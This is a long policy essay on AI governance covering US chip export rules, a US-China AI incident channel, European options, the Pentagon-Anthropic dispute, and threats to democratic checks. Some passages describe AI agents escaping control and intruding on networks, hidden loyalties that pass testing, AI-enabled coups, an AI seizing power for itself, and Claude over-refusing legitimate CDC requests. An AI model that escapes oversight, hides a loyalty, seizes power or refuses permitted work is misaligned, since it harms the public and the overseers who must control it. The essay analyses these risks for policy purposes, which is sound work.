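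Private companies do most of the checking. An exporter has to find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the operator won't say, the government presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule could turn out strict or lenient. The public can comment until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

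According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally ends Biden's diffusion rule, including its export control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers.

The best argument for these controls is that they gain time without requiring trust. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". The H200 is still the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, but he reports few orders, because Chinese companies are trying to develop their own. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export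 controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

Those missing orders also support the argument against the controls. A Chinese industry that expects to lose American supplies has a strong reason to replace them, and each replacement leaves Washington with less to restrict. Beijing calls the controls economic coercion and has threatened countermeasures. It can apply pressure of its own through rare-earth minerals, which Western manufacturers need. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated last year, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

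Negotiators can also trade the controls for other concessions. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule, according to the Commerce bureau that enforces the controls (BIS, 2026). Bessent's department therefore shapes the restrictions while he negotiates with the country they target. That could help him reach a deal on AI safety, but he could also give up a security measure in exchange for soybean purchases.

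### Exchanging warnings

The two governments held their first exchange on AI in September, during trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match on substance but not on vocabulary:

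| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept using "AI". The two governments differ more seriously about what the talks are for. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules and treats talks with Washington as an addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

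On 10 November Bessent said that each country would use the channel to notify the other promptly of serious incidents with its own models. The two sides would also compare ways of testing models before release. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had set the next round of talks for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. When Trump and Xi talked on 19 November, the scope and operation of the channel were still undecided, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

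Bessent also said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a foreign inspector can count missiles but can't see whether an officer thought about a target or just pressed "approve" on a software-generated list.

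The channel can work only if the governments first agree on what counts as an incident, which might be a stolen model, an intrusion by an agent or a market crash. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed settling this in November, along with reporting deadlines, the information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report.

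Each government also needs information to report. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that leading companies in the United States and China don't currently supply the information the channel would require. The United States has no federal reporting requirement for these companies. China has more authority over its companies but divides responsibility among its internet regulator, its industry and science ministries, its planning commission and other bodies. An American official on a hotline in mid-July could not have told China that OpenAI's agents were loose, because OpenAI didn't know until 20 July.

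Nobody can fully verify that a country reports its AI accidents. If one country doesn't report that its AI agent broke into a network in the other, the other learns of it only by finding the intrusion and tracing it. But a channel for reporting accidents costs almost nothing, and neither country gives up any of its lead by using it. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, a call within hours might prevent retaliation.

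A government that had ordered an attack could also call and falsely blame a runaway agent, so the country receiving the call would want technical evidence, such as the agent's logs. Calls may also go unanswered. Beijing declined one from the US defence secretary after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Regular contact between the people who would take the calls would help, and they could practise with invented incidents.

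### Agreeing on a slower pace

An agreement to slow down asks far more of both countries. Whether it could hold depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by racing while the other keeps its promise. Suppose the United States values the outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

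Let q be the chance that China complies. Slowing is worth 3q. If American officials think that racing alone would bring a great prize, they score that outcome 4, and racing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. That is always more than 3q, so they will cheat however likely China is to comply. If they think a lone racer would probably lose control of its own AI, they score that outcome 2, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1, so slowing is better whenever q is above one half.

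The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two different problems. Governments that fear losing control mainly need evidence that the other side is complying, while those that see a prize also need a penalty for cheating. If inspectors caught a cheat half the time and a caught cheat lost 4 points, the prize would fall from 4 to an expected 2, and a government's choice would again depend on whether it trusted the other side.

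Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start at the factories and record where each chip goes. They could then visit the large data centres and check what the chips are doing. For example, the operator could log a training run, then repeat a randomly chosen part of it in front of the inspectors to see whether the results match. Finding secret sites would take spies, satellite images, electricity records and employees willing to talk.

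Small sites are the hard part. Using the same chip speed as before, a secret run of 10^26 operations in six months would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 16,000 chips

The chips would draw 22 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, which is as much as an ordinary factory might use. A secret project a hundred times larger would be much easier to find. An agreement that limits only the largest runs is therefore easier to check, though better training methods would gradually weaken it.

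The case for slowing down together is that neither country can gain time for safety research by slowing down alone. The main objections are that a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage, and that even honest governments would have to let inspectors into their most valuable laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

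The two countries share some worries. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They had collected the documents by April 2024, before Trump returned to office. In both countries, officials and companies wrote about unreliable systems and the need for transparency. Negotiators could start with these shared concerns, though the governments might still refuse each other's inspectors. It would be easier to begin with testing methods, since neither government would have to reveal a model.

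### What Congress can do about foreign policy

The president and his officials negotiate with other countries. Congress can't send its own delegation to make a deal with Beijing, or order Trump to accept one. If he signed a formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. If all 100 voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them, as many as they would need to override a veto. Presidents often avoid this vote by signing an executive agreement, which their successors can abandon.

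Congress has more control over trade. It could write the chip limits into law, as some members are trying to do in the defence bill, so that Trump could not loosen them in negotiations. It could also pay for research on inspections, demand regular briefings on the dialogue, and require American companies to report the incidents that the channel is meant to cover.

Congress probably can't compel the administration to open talks with China on AI "red lines", such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, although an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, suggested it could do so through defence laws and conditions on funding. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China, but the office took part in talks anyway. The Justice Department argued that Congress couldn't use its control of money to dictate the president's diplomacy,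 while Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law. Lawmakers can make talks easier to hold, or more expensive or embarrassing to avoid, but they can't make an unwilling president reach an agreement.

### Twenty options for Europe

Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate or restrain. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, in *AI Preparedness*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked for measures that would serve Europe in five futures:

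- In Plateau, AI keeps improving but with diminishing returns, and freely available models spread.
- In Big AI, a few companies dominate and could cut off their customers.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China put competition ahead of safety.
- In Diplomacy, an accident or convincing evidence of danger leads to international rules, perhaps including a pause.
- In Takeoff, AI automates its own research and improves very quickly.

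The researchers began with more than 40 measures. Evaluators judged each one for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also said how confident they were in recommending each measure and chose their ten favourites. The team kept 20 measures that did well in all five futures, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and favourites. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a serious downside in some future. Six of the 20 received three stars for urgency, and the other 14 received two.

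One three-star option is a single European capital market. Member states would align their insolvency laws and financial supervision so that investors no longer face 27 sets of rules. According to CFG, European companies received only 6% of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023. EU pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% in the United States. The study rates the reform as critical in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios and less urgent in Plateau, with low political feasibility and high difficulty. Delay matters because the study estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $14 billion in 2030, so a reform that took ten years might help companies that use AI more than those trying to train frontier models.

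Special Compute Zones could produce results sooner. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and faster permits in these zones could attract private data centres without much public money. The benefit depends on who builds the data centres. An American company's data centre in Spain would still rely on American chips and managers, but Spanish officials could inspect it and a Spanish court could order it to disconnect a model.

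The third option would make Europe a broker between rivals. Europe would develop ways to track chips, run sensitive checks without exposing secrets, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. This option fits the Diplomacy scenario best, though it might also help after a near-disaster in the Arms Race scenario. It would be little use if Beijing saw Europe as an American ally rather than a neutral inspector. Even so, the United States and China would need tools like these before they could agree on a slower pace, and the research takes years.

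The study is less useful to a government that can afford only some of its measures. According to the study, governments shouldn't pick and choose from the list, and partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". If so, the measures are less robust than their scores suggest, because the scores cover different ways AI might develop but not the likely case that 27 governments agree on only half the list. Hiring experts at close to industry pay, another three-star option, looks safer because an agency would benefit even if the other measures failed.

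### What Brussels and London can demand

The EU has stronger legal powers over advanced models than the US federal government. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

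Britain has expertise but no legal power to make AI companies cooperate. According to Lee and Hedlin, its AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, six times that of the American testing centre. British developers released one notable model in 2025, while American developers released 59. The institute therefore depends mainly on foreign companies for access to models, which they could withdraw.

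| What they need | What the EU has | What Britain has | What still depends on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Legal power over models on its market | Voluntary access, sometimes before release | Models that companies use only internally or don't offer in Europe |
| Computing power | A small share of the world's total | Some public supercomputers | Supplies of the leading chips, and permission to import them |
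| Early warning | Incident reports from companies it regulates | Contacts in companies and allied intelligence services | Accidents during internal tests, and American intelligence |

The gaps could matter most with the newest models. While only Anthropic was using Mythos Preview, European officials would have found it hard to withdraw the model from the European market because it had never entered that market. They also can't override American export controls like those that blocked access to Anthropic's new models in June.

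### Can everyone else only adapt?

On a pessimistic view, these countries can prepare their hospitals, schools and tax systems for whatever American and Chinese companies build, but can't influence those companies' choices. This argument is strongest if AI advances quickly, because a regulator in Brussels might need months to investigate a model that its maker replaces in weeks. Washington can also retaliate, as Trump threatened to do in August 2025 with tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

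But AI also depends on these countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. This gives their governments influence in negotiations that last for years, but much less in a crisis, because the machines and chips already delivered would keep working. They have also found it hard to use this influence independently. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but largely under American pressure.

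Setting conditions on access to a large market works faster. A company that wants European customers has to give the Commission its safety documents, and it can then send similar ones to Australia or Canada with little extra work. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But a company can stay out of Europe, or release its best model there late. European businesses would then lack the model while their attackers might still have it.

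Smaller countries with many data centres have information that both powers want. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The United States could use such records to enforce its rule, and inspectors could use them to check a future agreement. Malaysia cannot easily refuse, because the Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

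China offers another way out of dependence on American companies. Xi has promised developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil and India, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government that downloads an open model can test it thoroughly and keep using it after a dispute with its developer. But the government still needs chips, and nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous. The United States has signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service. Joining one side may bring a country better supplies, but it also makes it harder for that country to mediate between the two.

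The claim that these countries can only adapt therefore seems too strong, at least while progress is gradual. They are unlikely to stop an American or Chinese company from training a model, but they can set conditions for buying it. Governments are large customers, and they could refuse to buy AI from any company that won't promise to report within 48 hours when its agents enter the country's networks. After the Medicare intrusion, Australia could put this clause in its contracts without waiting for Congress to act or for Washington and Beijing to agree on what an incident is. It would get better terms if Britain, Canada and Japan asked for the same clause.

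## Would elected governments still hold the power?

Australia can write a reporting clause into its contracts, but the clause will do little if the company is too important to punish. Companies might come to control systems that the state can't do without. A president might control those systems without Congress or the courts knowing how he uses them. A small group inside a company or a government might use AI to escape anyone else's control. A country could avoid one of these dangers and still face another. If a state took over every AI company, for example, no chief executive could defy it, but one politician might control all the strongest systems.

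### What companies and governments can do to each other

A frontier AI company knows what its newest model can do before anyone in government does. It employs many of the people who can train such a model, raises money without a vote in Congress, and chooses what to release and to whom. In early December 2026, Anthropic opened its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for government. The teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A private company therefore decides which government offices may use a tool to defend their own networks.

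The government has powers that no company can match, though each has limits:

| Lever | What the government can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and put them ahead of others | No court has decided whether this includes changing a model or dropping its terms of use |
| Export rules | Keep a model or chips from foreign customers | They have little effect on use at home |
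| Procurement | Set terms for a contract, or buy from someone else | The company can decline, and the government loses the product |
| Secrecy | Classify research and restrict who may work on it | Outsiders can no longer check the work |
| Force | Seize data centres and models, if a law or a judge allows it | The people who understand the models can resign |

Officials may not need to use any of these powers openly. A company that knows the government could block its exports may agree to a private request. This is quick, but it leaves no order for a judge or journalist to examine.

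### Who gave way in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic?

The two sides used several of these levers against each other in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

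On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused, and 73 minutes before the deadline President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

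Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes some of the evidence that damaged the government's case. The day after the Pentagon finalised the label, the official who had written the memorandum justifying it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

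On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design it to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a supplier that was open about its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

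The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. A company may be unable to access a model after delivering it, as Judge Lin found, but may still have trained it beforehand to refuse certain tasks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

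So far neither side has given way on the terms. By September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic lost its defence business but kept its two restrictions, and civilian agencies can still buy its products under the appeals ruling. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

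The Pentagon also seems to have accepted similar limits from OpenAI. The company says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact wording may matter a great deal, and so may OpenAI's tone, since it says companies should help inform such decisions and not make them alone.

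The US government could hurt Anthropic within hours, but it did not make the company supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The government could do without Claude because, as Hegseth told the company, it had many other vendors. If one company were a year ahead of the rest, officials would have to accept its conditions, go without the best system, or try to force the company to supply it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that if the armed forces depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what their equipment will do. Another argument for the Pentagon is democratic, since voters choose the president and Congress and nobody elected Amodei. On the other side, any seller can refuse a sale, and Anthropic's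 veto was weak because the restrictions were only contract terms and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a breach. Congress could settle the matter by writing its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that a company and a defence secretary wouldn't have to negotiate them.

### Private, public or shared?

Governments could leave AI development to private companies and regulate them. Several companies would then compete, so none would have all the strongest systems, and the state would stay separate from the firms it supervises. However, company boards answer to shareholders. If one company pulled far ahead, a few directors and investors would make decisions that affect everyone, and officials might learn of those decisions late.

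In a close partnership, companies build the systems and work with the state on using them. The Pentagon has roughly this arrangement now. The state gets advanced AI without having to run a laboratory, and the companies get contracts and protection. Each also gains reasons to protect the other. A company that depends on defence money may find it hard to refuse a request, and officials who depend on the company may regulate it leniently. The public has trouble seeing any of this. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) says reveal "an intimate relationship".

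Supporters of nationalisation argue that a public laboratory would not rush out a model to beat a competitor, and could better protect its models from theft. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of a disastrous mistake. But one executive would control both the strongest AI and the armed forces. Many researchers might leave, and China would probably treat the project as a weapons programme and speed up its own.

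A president would also need Congress to authorize a takeover. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court stopped him because no law allowed it. A statute did allow Woodrow Wilson to take over the railways in December 1917, and the companies got them back in March 1920. The government would have to pay the owners. By Senator Bernie Sanders' valuation, buying the largest American AI companies whole would cost about $14 trillion, or more than two and a half years of federal revenue. Taking only the laboratories could cost much less.

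An international project would spread control among several governments, so a government that turned authoritarian would face opposition from its partners. But the project would be slow to set up, and the United States would have to share a lead it now holds alone. Countries outside the project might try to steal its models or attack its data centres. If the project absorbed all the leading companies, no rival would remain to limit it.

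### Why replacing people removes a check

Ownership matters less if Congress, the courts and the civil service can all restrain whoever runs the state's AI. That restraint comes partly from formal rules and partly from leaders being unable to do much alone. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and many soldiers moved slowly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

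AI could weaken this check gradually, without anyone intending it:

1. Agencies give routine work to AI because it is cheaper and often better. Each decision is easy to defend.
2. Fewer people see what the agency does, so fewer can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist.
3. The remaining staff lose bargaining power, because their managers can replace them too.
4. Drones and robots take over work from police officers and soldiers. Until they do, a leader who wants to use force still needs many armed people to agree.
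5. In the end, a leader needs only the few people who control the AI's instructions.

Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people, and each would comply with a probability of 90%. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If AI does 18 of those jobs and obeys every order, only two people have to comply, and the chance is 0.9^2 = 81%.

People don't really decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, and fear can keep a whole unit quiet. A determined leader may also keep asking until someone agrees. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order. The two refusals still showed Congress and the public that something was badly wrong.

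Copies of an AI model are much less independent of one another than people are. A thousand copies will usually make the same choice, so the people who train the model largely decide in advance whether all of them will obey an illegal order or all will refuse. A bureaucracy staffed by AI could therefore resist illegal orders more strongly than a human one, or fail to resist them at all.

The argument depends on AI being reliable enough to run an agency with few staff, and on robots being able to replace soldiers. The Pentagon already uses AI agents on a large scale, but they run software tasks, which is far easier than occupying a capital city. AI will probably be able to replace clerks well before robots can replace infantry.

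### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

*AI-enabled coups*, a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI that is loyal to him instead of to the law or the office. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to become strong enough to take over.

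Each route depends on conditions that may not hold. Personal loyalty works only if nobody else can inspect or change the AI's instructions. A hidden loyalty has to go undetected in testing, and enough engineers have to miss it or keep quiet. Exclusive access gives a decisive advantage only if the best private system is far ahead of what everyone else has. Anthropic's six-week lead with Mythos Preview was probably too short for anyone to seize power. Such leads could grow if AI begins to automate AI research, because a company might then gain more from using a model in secret than from selling it.

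A reader discussing the work on the online forum LessWrong argued that a coup of this kind could easily end with the AI in charge. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and they could hardly use people to supervise it while it did so. If the AI had aims of its own, they would have given it a chance to take power for itself. The same reader granted that if the AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotters, that would be some evidence that AI does what people tell it to.

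This objection gives a plotter good reason to hesitate, but it won't deter someone who trusts his AI too much, and it makes the outcome no better for anyone else. Safeguards against coups and against uncontrollable AI overlap, because both require that several people can see and stop what the strongest systems are doing.

### Could one AGI project govern the world?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The project's leaders would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the simplest choice is their own governing board's. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The board would then decide whether to keep that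 power or give it away.

The argument holds only if a project's AI reliably obeys its board, progress is very fast for long enough to matter, the project can manage without outside suppliers, and other countries fail to stop it in time. Those countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips unless the project shared its model. A company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and has far more force. The note, which its author calls work in progress, doesn't establish how fast or concentrated such progress would be. If factories, energy supplies or rival laboratories slow the leader down, the argument fails.

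Anyone who takes the possibility seriously, Forethought argues, should look more favourably on a project that a coalition of democratic governments runs. The note does not claim that such a project would be best once other considerations come in. It gives several reasons and design rules:

- Companies have never had to govern a country, and a private AGI might answer only to its chief executive. Officials would probably step in anyway, in a hurry and without allies.
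- Each member country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted roughly by size. Otherwise a country could gain power after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
- The arrangement would be temporary, like the interim rules under which the satellite organisation Intelsat began in 1964.
- Countries outside it would get large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, so that they had less reason to attack.

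A government project may be less likely than a private one to become an autocracy if it gains world power, but it may also be more likely to gain that power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a private project has a 2% chance of gaining world power and an 80% chance of becoming an autocracy if it does, while a government project has chances of 10% and 30%. The overall risk of autocracy is then 1.6% for the private project and 3% for the government one. In its work on coups, Forethought also warns about governments whose leaders have exclusive access to the strongest systems, and a national AGI project could give leaders that access.

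Limiting the coalition to democracies is also debatable. The note measures representation in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is eight powers of ten, and going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more, so most of the gain comes before the whole world is included. But most people alive would still have no vote, and governments in Africa and much of Asia are unlikely to accept this argument. The note replies that a fully global democracy is less feasible and might be more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Even in the countries most likely to join, 31% did.

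### What if the state is too weak?

If a government never acquires AI because it fears abusing it, other people could still use the technology against its citizens. According to unwire.hk, some participants in an earlier Anthropic pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, though the company has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. One analyst at the government contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Criminals with a comparable tool could search a hospital's network just as quickly, while a public agency without one would be checking its own network by hand.

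People who can't rely on the state for protection will buy it from someone else. If only two or three companies could defend a bank or a power grid, their decisions about whom to protect, and at what price, would begin to resemble a government's. Regulation would also weaken, because an inspector who can't understand a model has to accept the company's description of it.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the space between these dangers the "narrow corridor". In their book of that title, they argue that people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state, and that each has to keep up with the other. Applied to AI, this would mean giving officials and their overseers new abilities at the same time. If Congress paid for 50 people to test models, it might also pay for its own auditors to employ ten more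 who could tell whether the tests were honest.

The width of the corridor depends partly on how cheap dangerous AI becomes. If only a few huge data centres can train it, a government can supervise those and leave everyone else alone. If a laptop can run a model that helps people make a pathogen, policing misuse might require watching millions of homes. Money would then be better spent on vaccines, software repairs and other defences that don't require surveillance.

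### Which safeguards could be ready in time?

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Could it be ready before the systems? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative oversight | The president and agencies, and companies through subpoenas | Congress has the power now but few technical staff | The majority may protect its own president or never hear about a secret system |
| Courts | Governments and companies | They exist already | Cases take months, and judges often defer on national security |
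| Whistleblower protection | Managers in companies and agencies | Yes, if Congress passes a law soon | AI replaces the people who would have spoken up |
| AI that follows the law | Anyone who gives the AI orders | Companies can train models to refuse, but nobody can prove they always will | Someone retrains the model or misleads it about the law |
| Shared control | The few people with access to the strongest models | Yes, if companies and governments agree | The people sharing control collude, or can't agree in a crisis |

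Trump has told federal contractors to notify his staff when Congress requests information about their government work and to cooperate with his staff on the answers, according to a news summary carried with Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. A committee investigating how the executive branch uses AI might therefore receive evidence that the executive branch helped prepare. The committee would also have little expertise of its own to rely on, because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

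Anthropic's lawsuits show what courts can and can't do. One judge suspended an order by the president within four weeks. The appeals court in Washington refused to do so in April, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against wartime decisions about military AI. At the hearing in May, two of its judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Courts also need someone to bring a case. Anthropic could afford years of litigation, but a person under secret surveillance may not know she has a reason to sue.

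Many such cases begin with a whistleblower. Protecting whistleblowers is cheap and fairly quick to introduce, but the protection becomes less valuable as agencies replace staff with AI. A department that once had 500 people who might notice a crime could have five. It may be worth keeping people in some posts because they can object, even when AI does the job better.

Training AI to refuse illegal orders could make up for some of the lost human refusals. The training would apply to every copy of the model at all times, but the model would have to identify which orders are illegal. Lawyers disagree about when surveillance and the use of force are legal, and a president can usually find one who will write a favourable opinion. A cautious model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests about diseases from the Centers for Disease Control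 and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

The September appeals ruling creates another difficulty. If the Pentagon may blacklist a supplier because it fears the supplier's model will refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised, companies have a reason to sell it models that refuse nothing. A company that built in refusals when others didn't could lose the contract to a competitor. Congress could remove that pressure by requiring every model the government buys to refuse clearly defined crimes, such as detaining legislators to prevent a vote.

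Shared control might require two people from separate departments to approve any retraining or copying of a company's strongest model, just as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. For government systems, one approval could come from an official whom the president can't dismiss, though the Supreme Court has made such posts harder to create. Buying from several suppliers also helps, because a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not affect the others. The Pentagon's move away from Claude suggests that it can change suppliers in months if comparable ones exist.

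If not all of these safeguards can be ready soon, two-person control and whistleblower protection are natural ones to start with. They don't depend on unsolved technical problems, and they would help against a corrupt manager even if AI never threatened a government.

### The same powers serve an emergency and an abuse

A good emergency power works quickly, needs few people and allows some secrecy, which would also make it useful to a leader who wanted to get rid of his opponents. The same kind of order that stops an AI agent from breaking into hospitals could cut off the software an opposition party uses to organise its campaign, and inspectors who can find a secret training run can also find a newspaper's servers.

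A rule that delays an abuse of power by two days also delays a real rescue by two days, so safeguards don't remove the conflict between preventing abuse and acting quickly. A government that wants to act within the hour has to trust whoever is in office, and it can eliminate the risk of abuse only by accepting a slower response to disasters.

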